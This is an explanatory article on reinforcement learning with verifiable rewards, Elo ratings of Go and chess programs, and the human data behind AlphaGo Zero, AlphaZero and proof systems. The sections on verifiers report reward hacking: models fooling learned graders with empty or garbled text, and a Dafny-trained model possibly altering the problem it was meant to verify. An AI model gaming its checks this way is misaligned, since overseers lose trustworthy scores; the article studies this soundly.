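# Superhuman results from reinforcement learning against verifiers, and the human data behind them

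## Reinforcement learning, verifiers and the five ways human data can enter

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and changes to score higher in future. Since 2017 researchers have used it to build systems that play Go and chess better than any person, and others that prove olympiad theorems or write competition programs at or near the level of the best human contestants. In all these fields, a machine can check the result. The rules of Go determine who won, a proof checker determines whether a proof holds, and a set of tests shows, more or less, whether a program works. The systems differ greatly in how much people contributed to them.

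### Learning from a score

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the parts. Suppose a program plays the crosses. Its policy is the rule by which it picks a move in each position. Its reward is 1 for a won game and 0 for anything else. Because the reward arrives only at the end, the program also needs some idea of how promising the earlier positions were, and for this it can keep a table with one number per position, its current guess at the chance of winning from there. The number is 1 where three crosses already stand in a row, 0 where the game has ended in a loss or a draw, and 0.5 everywhere else to begin with. The program mostly picks the move that leads to the highest number, and now and then picks at random, since otherwise it would never find out about moves it had underrated. After each move it shifts the value of the position it left, s, toward the value of the position it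 reached, s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

With α = 0.1, the value of a position one move short of a win rises from 0.5 to 0.55 the first time the program wins from it, and to 0.595 the second time. Over many games, the updates spread back to positions nearer the opening.

Search means looking ahead before moving. The program tries out its possible moves, the opponent's replies, and its answers to those replies, then picks a move. On a nine-square board, it can follow every line of play to the end. Go has far too many lines for that, so a Go program must limit its search to the few that look promising.

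Nothing in the table came from a human player. Supervised learning, the more familiar method, would have shown the program thousands of positions, each labelled with the move a good player made there, and trained it to reproduce those moves. Reinforcement learning trains the program only to increase its score, so the program can in principle become better than the people it might have copied.

The large systems replace the table with a neural network, but they run a similar loop of proposing something, checking it and reinforcing what passed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for board games. A search guided by the network picks the moves for both sides, which makes the training self-play. The final position scores −1, 0 or +1 under the rules. Training then adjusts the network's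 parameters to bring its forecast closer to the actual result and its preferred moves closer to those the search selected. The improved network plays the next games.

The loop is even simpler for a language model. In *ReSyn* (2026), the training program draws a question, the model writes a batch of candidate answers a₁ to a_G, and a checking procedure V gives each answer a reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The update makes the answers that pass more probable and the others less so. If two of sixteen answers pass, for example, training pushes the model toward those two. If none pass, the model has almost nothing to learn from, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the rarity of positive scores among the method's main difficulties. The usual name for the method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu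 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models.

A Go network can start reinforcement learning from random parameters, whereas a language model has already been trained on a large body of mostly human-written text or code. This first training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some task. Reinforcement learning may begin directly from the base model, as in the experiments of Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, or after fine-tuning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their model on mathematical and coding examples before training it to mark proofs.

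### Verifiers and learned graders

A verifier is a procedure, usually written by people, that scores an output as right or wrong without a person judging it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives unit tests for code and exact matching of answers in mathematics as the typical cases. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, adds that such a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, which matters when training requires millions of scores.

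A verifier can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues examined three widely used programs that compare a model's final answer to a mathematics question with the known answer. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct, but they rejected on average 14% of correct answers because hand-written rules do not cover every way of writing the same quantity, such as 180 minutes for 3 hours. They rejected correct answers more often when the models being tested were stronger. These figures rely on GPT-4o's judgments of which answers were correct, which agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000. Shao and colleagues stress that matching answers can also reward a model for reaching the right number through bad reasoning.

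Developers of chat assistants have long used a different source of reward, a reward model trained on human preferences. People compare answers and say which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and its prediction serves as the score. The score reflects what people like, so a false answer that reads well may score highly. There may be no better way to judge whether a reply was helpful, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* accordingly treats verifiable rewards as a complement to preference training.

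A learned grader falls between the two. It is a model trained to judge whether outputs are correct, often on marks that people gave. Shao and colleagues built one to reward proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, which they could not check mechanically. Mathematical experts scored sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Shao and colleagues then trained the grader by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's mark and s′ the grader's. This reward did not stop the grader from giving a flawed proof the right mark while inventing the faults it listed, so the experts also marked the grader's reports, and a second grader trained on those marks checked the first. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced the experts entirely, but those labels extended a standard that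 people had set.

Shao and colleagues call this model a "verifier", and Huang and colleagues write of "model-based verifiers", but training against a learned grader differs from training against a proof checker. Huang and colleagues trained a language model against their hand-written rules plus a small second model, which re-examined whatever the rules had rejected. With an off-the-shelf second model, the average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. A second model that they had fine-tuned for marking was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, yet the language model trained against it peaked at only 55.6. Fine-tuned graders were more open to reward hacking, in which the model under training finds patterns that the grader wrongly accepts. In separate tests, empty characters or garbled text sometimes fooled the graders. Graders that return only a verdict, with no written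 reasoning, were notably harder to fool. Still, a high score from a learned grader is weaker evidence than a high score from a proof checker, and it gets weaker the harder a system has trained against that grader.

### What the rules of Go, Lean and program tests guarantee

The rules of a board game come closest to a perfect verifier. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, list what the Go program AlphaGo Zero was given: the legal moves in each position, a rule that the game ends when both players pass or after 722 moves, and Tromp–Taylor scoring, a version of the Go rules precise enough for a computer to count the board without the players agreeing on which stones are dead. Winning under these rules is all that anyone wants from a Go program, so the verifier checks exactly what its developers intend. A win doesn't measure how strong the winner is, however,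 because beating a weak opponent scores the same as beating a champion. A program that only plays itself must therefore face outside opponents before anyone can tell how strong it has become.

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a machine to check every step. Mathlib is its library of human-written definitions and theorems, which new proofs build on. Before Lean can check a proof, the problem has to be written as a formal statement, which is a statement in Lean or a similar language. If Lean accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms and the definitions it uses. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the problem people had in mind.

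*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive.) A faithful formal version says that if K is compact and not empty, and f is continuous on K, then there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. A second version leaves out "not empty". It is false, because an empty set has no point where f could reach a maximum, so a system could search for a proof indefinitely. The English sentence leaves out the same words, but a mathematician supplies them without noticing. A third version reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", so it says that for every y in K there is an x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is easy to prove by choosing x = y. Lean would accept the proof and a training loop would reward it, but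 the real theorem would remain unproved.

This matters because much of the translation is now automatic. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) defines autoformalization as turning ordinary mathematical language into the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. The instructions to the translating model in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describe a valid proof of a wrong or empty statement as the number one failure. *AIProver* (2026) has its model check the English theorem clause by clause against the formal version, then check the formal version for conditions that the English never imposed. Both precautions are sensible, but they are only as reliable as the language model that carries them out.

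Program tests guarantee the least, because a pass shows only that the program behaved correctly on the inputs tested. Each test feeds the program an input and compares the output with the expected one. For example, suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts its running maximum at zero. It passes every test in which the list contains a positive number, but fails on any list of negative numbers. If the tests used in training include no such list, training will reinforce the bug.

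Programmers can close this gap by proving a program correct against a written specification, but somebody has to get the specification right, which is a form of the same problem as with Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a language model trained on rewards from the checker for Dafny, a programming language built for such proofs. Programs that compiled but did not verify earned partial credit. The reward climbed quickly. According to the paper, this doesn't necessarily mean that verification improved, because the model could also have raised its reward by exploiting quirks of the prompt or altering the problem it was supposed to verify.

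### The five human inputs

Even a flawless verifier gives a system only a score. People can supply the rest of what the system works with at five points.

1. What the starting model learned from people. AlphaProof, a theorem prover, began as a pretrained language model, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).
2. The training problems. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics.
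3. The translation of problems into checkable form. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the six problems by hand before AlphaProof and its companion system for geometry began work.
4. The verifier. Google DeepMind thanks the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible." Where a learned grader takes the verifier's place, the experts' marks belong here.
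5. Help at test time, meaning whatever else people supply once the system faces the problem, such as a hint or a choice among several attempts. A mild case is the set of marking rubrics that Shao and colleagues wrote, against which their model judges its own drafts during a contest problem.

The human inputs differ enormously in size. The rules of Go fit on a page, while a pretraining corpus may hold a large part of what people have put online. A system may also use an input it doesn't need. The first AlphaGo learned from human experts' moves, but its successors did better without them.

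Claims of "no human data" usually concern only one of the five inputs. The AlphaZero program of Silver and colleagues started with "no domain knowledge except the game rules", and those rules are the fourth input. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and He (2024) use "demonstration" to mean a proof written by a person, and their system, AlphaGeometry, trained without any. The claim does not cover who wrote the olympiad problems or who put them into a form the system could read. Google DeepMind reports that the next version solved a contest problem in 19 seconds, measured from when the system received the formal version of the problem.

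AlphaProof shows that one system can depend heavily on human data in some of these ways and little in others. Google DeepMind says it "trains itself", which is a fair description of the proofs, since the training loop reinforces proofs that the system found and Lean checked. The description fits the problems less well, because training used about one million problems written in ordinary mathematical language. A Gemini language model, fine-tuned for the task, translated these into formal statements, so the third input was largely automatic in training, but it was entirely manual at the olympiad. Mistranslation matters less in training, because a valid proof of a mistranslated problem is often still useful practice, whereas in the contest it earns no marks.

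For each of these systems, we can ask how far it surpassed the best people and which of the five inputs it relied on. The answers are independent, since a system can be far stronger than any human while relying heavily on human data, or use almost none and play badly. Scores don't always show how far a system surpassed people. Chess and Go ratings have no fixed upper limit, but an olympiad paper is capped at 42 points however good the contestant is.

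## What counts as going beyond human level

"Superhuman" can mean that a system beats the best people head to head, ranks above them in a contest, does the same work faster or more cheaply, or solves a problem that no person has solved. Each of these claims can be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Showing that a system beats the best human players requires enough games against them. ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that even 20 wins in 20 games support only a win rate of at least 83%, at 95% confidence.

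In a problem-solving contest, the system and the people don't play against each other, so the comparison depends on giving everyone the same problems, time limit and marking. The problems also have to be new, because a language model may have seen old ones with their solutions during pretraining.

If speed were the only criterion, a pocket calculator would be superhuman. A claim that a system works faster or more cheaply than people holds only if its results are equally good and the comparison counts all the time and money spent, including on failed attempts and on any work people did beforehand, such as putting a problem into formal language.

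A solution to an open problem must be correct, which a proof checker can sometimes verify, and new, which takes a literature search to establish. It also matters how hard capable people had tried, since some problems stay open only because few people have looked at them. A system can solve one of these and still fail at exercises that most specialists find easy.

### The Elo formula

For games, the usual measure is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for American chess players. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into a forecast:

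E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B, and E is A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If A has 2000 points and B has 1800, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Since 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. With a gap of 400 points, E is about 0.91.

After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K determines how much one game counts. With K = 10, the value for top chess players, A's rating rises 2.4 points if A beats B and falls 7.6 if A loses.

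The rating formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone in a group would not change any forecast for games between them. We therefore can't use a rating of 3500 in a group of chess programs to compare them with people until some member of the group has played someone outside it.

### From machine ratings to human ones

Playing the program against people solves this only until the program wins every game. Its score is then 1, which the formula gives only for an infinite gap. To measure a large gap, testers put weaker programs between the program and the people and add up the smaller gaps.

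Each step in such a chain can go wrong. *Chess.com Computer Ratings* (2020) describes how the website Chess.com set the scale for its computer championship by running a tournament that included programs from an existing computer rating list, then deriving all its ratings from the results. The program Ethereal was rated 3578, which is comparable to human ratings only to the extent that the older list is. The Computer Chess Index (2026) enters some programs on Lichess, a public chess site, to link its ratings to a scale that people know. It warns that the two scales are not directly comparable, because the playing conditions differ.

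Wang and colleagues worked out a full chain for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The amount of search matters here, and they count it in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

1. They assume from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record that, at 80,000 visits, it would win at least 90% of games against the world's top player, whose rating was 3845. This puts it about 400 points higher, at 4245.
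2. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, which makes 4395. An early KataGo network played slightly better than that version.
3. The newest KataGo network, choosing moves with no search at all, won 27 of 3,200 games against the early network at 1,600 visits. That is a gap of about 823 points. Extrapolating the early network from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds another 834.
4. Subtracting both from 4395 leaves 2738 for the newest network without search, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits per move it gains 1,762 points and reaches 4500, more than 600 above the best human.

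The assumption in the first step is generous. Replacing the 90% with the 83% lowers the whole chain by about 120 points, which still leaves KataGo at 512 visits far ahead of everyone.

The method did much worse on a copy of AlphaZero that had never played a person. Wang and colleagues estimated this copy's rating at 3813, just below the best human, when they started from Pachi, an older Go program with a known amateur rank. They got 3419 when they gave Pachi ten times as much search, and 3174, somewhere in the world's top 300, when they started from the weaker program GnuGo. A fourth estimate, based on the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, put the copy slightly above Lee. The first estimate spans a gap of 1,868 points between Pachi and the copy, at which the weaker player should score about one point in 47,000 games, too rarely for any practical number of games to confirm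 directly.

### Full marks, extra attempts and the choice of rivals

An exam with a maximum mark has a ceiling effect, meaning that it cannot distinguish between contestants who reach the maximum. A contestant who can just about solve the six problems of an olympiad paper gets the same maximum score of 42 as one who could have solved six much harder problems. If a machine scores 42 on a paper where some pupils also do, it has matched the best pupils, but the result does not show whether it is better than them. Showing that requires problems that the best people fail to finish, or a measure without a maximum.

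Whether a program counts as superhuman can depend on how much computing it uses. Without search, KataGo's newest network played at the level of a weak professional. At 8 visits per move its estimated rating was 3063, within the world's top 500, and Wang and colleagues call it superhuman only above 128 visits. Its rating rises by about the same amount each time the number of visits doubles. Wang and colleagues doubt that people improve as regularly with more thinking time, so a program may be ahead of them under one time limit and behind under another.

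Repeated attempts can make a weak system look strong. If a system solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and k = 50, it is 99.5%. If a proof checker picks out a successful attempt, the system has still found the proof without human help, although it used fifty attempts and a human contestant submits only one paper. If a person picks out the successful attempt, the system has received human help at test time.

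The choice of rivals matters just as much. Olympiad contestants are school pupils, and a system that outscores the average medallist may still lose to the best contestant, who may be weaker than the best living mathematician. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo without search to people on KGS, an online Go server, and found it roughly level with Europe's top 100. They advise caution about such rankings because people concentrate less online than in tournaments, and some may cheat by consulting a program. Players can also face the same bot many times and look for a weakness, while the bot doesn't change.

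### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues automated this search for a weakness by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Like any player, it could only place stones or pass. During training, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not look at its parameters.

The adversary's network started from random parameters and learned by reinforcement learning much as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that always loses learns little, so training started against early, weak versions of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, training moved on to stronger versions, and later to versions with more search.

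The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training used. It left a few stones scattered in areas that KataGo dominated. KataGo passed as though those areas were safe, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. KataGo lost because Tromp–Taylor scoring, under which it had trained, gives a player no credit for an empty area that also touches enemy stones. After a hand-written rule restricted when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

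Repeating the training against the restricted KataGo produced a second adversary with a more serious attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. This adversary leads KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

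Amateurs beat the adversary, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human strength. It also won 72% of 50 games against KataGo at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

This result violates the Elo chain's assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Judged only by its games against KataGo, the adversary would be rated about 600 points above KataGo, and therefore far above any person. A single rating per player cannot describe three players who beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Ratings linked through several programs are reliable only where such circles are rare.

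Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and used it without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games on KGS against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the researchers, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against the strong Go programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

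Wang and colleagues distinguish average strength from worst-case strength. KataGo's results in ordinary games still stand, since the adversary plays poor Go and its wins are not evidence about ordinary play. The test was also harsher than any a human champion faces, because the adversary played about a million training games, many of them against copies of KataGo that could not learn from a defeat. But Pelrine needed only game records to learn how to beat KataGo, and amateurs handle these positions correctly. KataGo is therefore superhuman in the sense that it would beat any professional who plays normally, but a person can still beat it.

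### Three attempts at a defence

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions with the ring attack under way. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, calls this partially successful. The new networks beat the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won many games again.

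Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Their main standard was that nobody should be able to make the program commit a losing blunder that a person would avoid. They also asked how much computation a successful attack needs and whether more search helps the defender.

Researchers found new versions of the ring attack that worked against Wu's improved networks. They also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it worked less well against deeper search. Developing it took 6% as much computing as training the network.

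For their own defence, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat the earlier adversaries nearly every time. But a new adversary, trained separately, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, after less than 5% as much training. That adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, although the last adversary from the nine rounds kept winning at much higher visit counts.

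| Program attacked | Visits per move | Games the adversary won | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, over twice as much such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
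| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Each defence failed against an adversary trained to beat it, but the rows show different adversaries, so they don't measure steady progress or decline. The defences increased the computing needed for attacks, and defending against any one known attack took little computing. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so faster ways to find attacks might help the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly and doesn't need to train an opponent.

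The last row of the table concerns the cause of this weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its reading of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local test of whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it reaches top human level at 32,768 visits, but it still lost to the ring attack.

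They now suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges, so its training never corrects the error. To repair the program, Wu had to bring in those positions from outside. He wrote the first ones by hand and added more as online players found new configurations, so people supplied some of the program's training problems.

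## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, trained from the rules alone

KataGo's training method goes back to AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became far stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, without training on any human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, beat champion programs in chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

Earlier versions of AlphaGo started from human games. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, used two neural networks. One learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by reinforcement learning. The other learned to predict who would win when the first played against itself. AlphaGo Lee, a larger but similar program, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Both programs took hand-designed features of the position as input and judged positions partly by rollouts, which are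 fast games played out to the end by a simple policy. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the human games, the features and the rollouts, and merged the two networks into one.

### The network, the search and the loss

The network, with parameters θ, takes a position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s). The first output, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that forecasts the result for the player to move. The input includes each side's stones in the eight most recent positions, because Go forbids repeating a position and the network can't tell from the current board alone which moves would repeat one. It also includes the colour of the player to move.

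In an untrained network both outputs are noise. Monte Carlo tree search improves on them by building a tree of possible continuations. For each move a from a position s, the search stores the number of times it has tried the move, N(s, a), the average evaluation of the positions that followed, Q(s, a), and the network's probability for the move, P(s, a). Each simulation has three steps.

1. From the current position, the search follows the move with the highest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), then does the same from the next position, until it leaves the tree.
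2. It runs the network once on the new position and stores the resulting probabilities as P for the moves available there. If the game is over, the rules supply the result.
3. It goes back along the path, adds 1 to N for each move on it, and updates each Q to include the new evaluation.

The term U is

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

where the sum counts all the visits to moves from s, and c sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have turned out well. U favours moves that the network considers likely and the search has seldom tried. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits to moves from a position. Move A has P = 0.5, 80 visits and Q = 0.10, so U is 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.06, and the total is 0.16. Move B has P = 0.1, only 4 visits and Q = 0.05. Its U is 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.20, which makes 0.25, so the search tries B before A even though A looks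 better so far. If B disappoints, its Q falls and the search returns to A.

In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then converted the visit counts into a second set of move probabilities, π, with each move's probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is its visit count. With τ = 1, a move that received half the visits has a probability of one half. With τ close to 0, the program always plays the most visited move. Training games used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves, for variety, and a value near 0 afterwards. At the start of each search, the program also mixed random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's probabilities so that it would sometimes explore moves the network had given low probabilities.

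When a game ends, every position in it becomes a training example, labelled with the search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player won, it equals 0.64. The second term, the cross-entropy, measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the search. If the search gave two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the network gave them 0.5 each, the term is about 0.69. It falls to its minimum of about 0.50 when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term penalises large parameters, which discourages the network from memorising particular games. Its constant c is 0.0001 and is unrelated to the c in the search formula.

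The network improves because the search usually finds stronger moves than the network would pick alone. Training the network towards π teaches it to reach in a single evaluation what had taken 1,600 simulations, and the next search starts from that better network. The forecasts also improve, because they are trained on games between stronger players. At first, the only useful information is the result of each finished game. Even games between two random players produce a winner, though, and few tasks outside board games give a learner that much to start from.

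Silver and colleagues also made sure a new network was stronger before using it to generate training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

### The 3-day and 40-day runs

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. After three hours the program played much like a human beginner, capturing stones wherever it could. By 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups can survive. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred previously unknown variations. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, a type of capture that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things a person learns about Go.

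AlphaGo Zero outperformed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played it against the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same match conditions, with two hours per player. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Training required much more hardware, including 64 graphics processors just to adjust the network's parameters. Scientific American's *AI versus AI* mistakenly described the four TPUs as the training hardware.

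A record of 100 straight wins supports a win rate of at least 96%, or an Elo gap of at least about 570 points, by the same calculation used for ELF OpenGo's unbeaten record.

The second run used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days, with 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament at five seconds per move, which gave these ratings:

| Program | Human games in training | Hand-designed features and rollouts | Elo rating |
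|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | At the start | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | No | 3,055 |

The last two rows differ by 2,130 points, so most of the program's strength depends on search. Without it, the network is a little weaker than AlphaGo Fan.

AlphaGo Master is the most instructive rival because it used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games, and it kept the hand-designed features and the rollouts. In January 2017 it won 60–0 online against top professionals. It also beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Against AlphaGo Zero it lost a 100-game match 11–89. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point rating lead predicts a score of 1/(1 + 10^(−327/400)),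 or about 87%. Chance alone would often move a 100-game result by three or four wins, so the match agrees well with the ratings. The match is a fair check on the ratings because it allowed two hours per player, while the ratings came from games with five-second moves.

The connection to human ratings is weaker, because all of AlphaGo Zero's opponents in these tests were programs. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because the AlphaGo versions' ratings were unrealistically high without them, so the comparison with human ratings depends on two short matches. AlphaGo Zero was still almost certainly far above people in ordinary play, because it beat Master heavily and Master had beaten every professional it faced. The later attacks on KataGo are a reason to limit the claim to ordinary play.

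### The same network trained on human games

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee differ in so many ways that a match between them can't isolate the effect of human data. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with the same design as the one in the 3-day run, on games from the KGS server. This network was trained to predict the human player's move in each position instead of the search probabilities. Both networks then played with the same kind of search.

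The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training and kept improving. The human-trained network still predicted human moves better. In a set of professional games, its most probable move matched the professional's in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy different in kind from human play.

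They also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won the professional games, but their table shows the reverse. The human-trained network's error was 0.207 (0 is perfect), against 0.177 for the network that had never seen a human game. Part of the reason may be that, when training on human games, they gave results only a hundredth of the usual weight to stop the network from memorising them.

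A network trained to copy human moves also learns people's mistakes, and its targets stay fixed, whereas search produces stronger targets as the network improves. But the experiment tests less than the paper's title suggests. The KGS games came from amateurs, so the result doesn't show how far copying the best professionals would go. The human-trained network also wasn't trained further by self-play, so the experiment didn't test human data as a starting point. A direct test would train one network on human games and then by self-play, and another by self-play alone, with everything else equal.

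Master comes closest to the missing half of that test, but it also differs from AlphaGo Zero in its features and rollouts, so the 89–11 result doesn't isolate the effect of human games. Master started from human games but still surpassed human level once self-play replaced copying. It had therefore already passed the limits of human knowledge that Silver and Hassabis credit AlphaGo Zero's method with removing. The evidence establishes that human games were unnecessary for superhuman Go and that copying amateur games was a poor substitute for self-play. Whether starting from human games does any lasting harm remains open.

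### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

AlphaZero removed some of what was specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what the position means, so AlphaGo Zero had eight versions of every training position. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero didn't use it in any of the three games. It predicted an expected score, to allow for draws. It also dropped the 400-game test for new networks and updated one network continuously. The settings were the same across games, except for the amount of exploration noise and, in the final version, the learning-rate schedule.

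DeepMind used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

Silver and colleagues published the first AlphaZero results as a preprint in December 2017. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. Training was this short largely because 5,000 TPUs generated the games. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate them. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero then won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. It beat the shogi champion Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and it won 60 of 100 Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

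The conditions of the chess match were open to several objections. Each program had one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones. Its table of already analysed positions was limited to 1 gigabyte. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second, or 4.2 billion per move, so the table had less than one byte for each position. The version of Stockfish used was also the previous year's champion. The claims had not been peer reviewed until the journal *Science* accepted the work, as VentureBeat noted at the time.

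*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in December 2018, reports a much larger rematch against Stockfish. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. It also won matches that began from common human openings and from the championship's set of openings, as well as matches against the newest development version of Stockfish as of January 2018 and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book. In shogi it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, and in Go it won 61% against AlphaGo Zero, again the version from the shorter run.

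The rematch addressed the complaints about the clock, the version and the lack of an opening book. It couldn't settle what would count as equal hardware, because Stockfish can't use TPUs, but AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which suggests it could have won with a considerable hardware handicap. The margin was smaller than in the first match. Counting the 839 draws as half points, AlphaZero scored 57.5%, a lead of about 52 Elo points. Frequent draws between strong chess programs compress Elo differences, but 52 points is still a modest lead over a program whose evaluation people had designed by hand.

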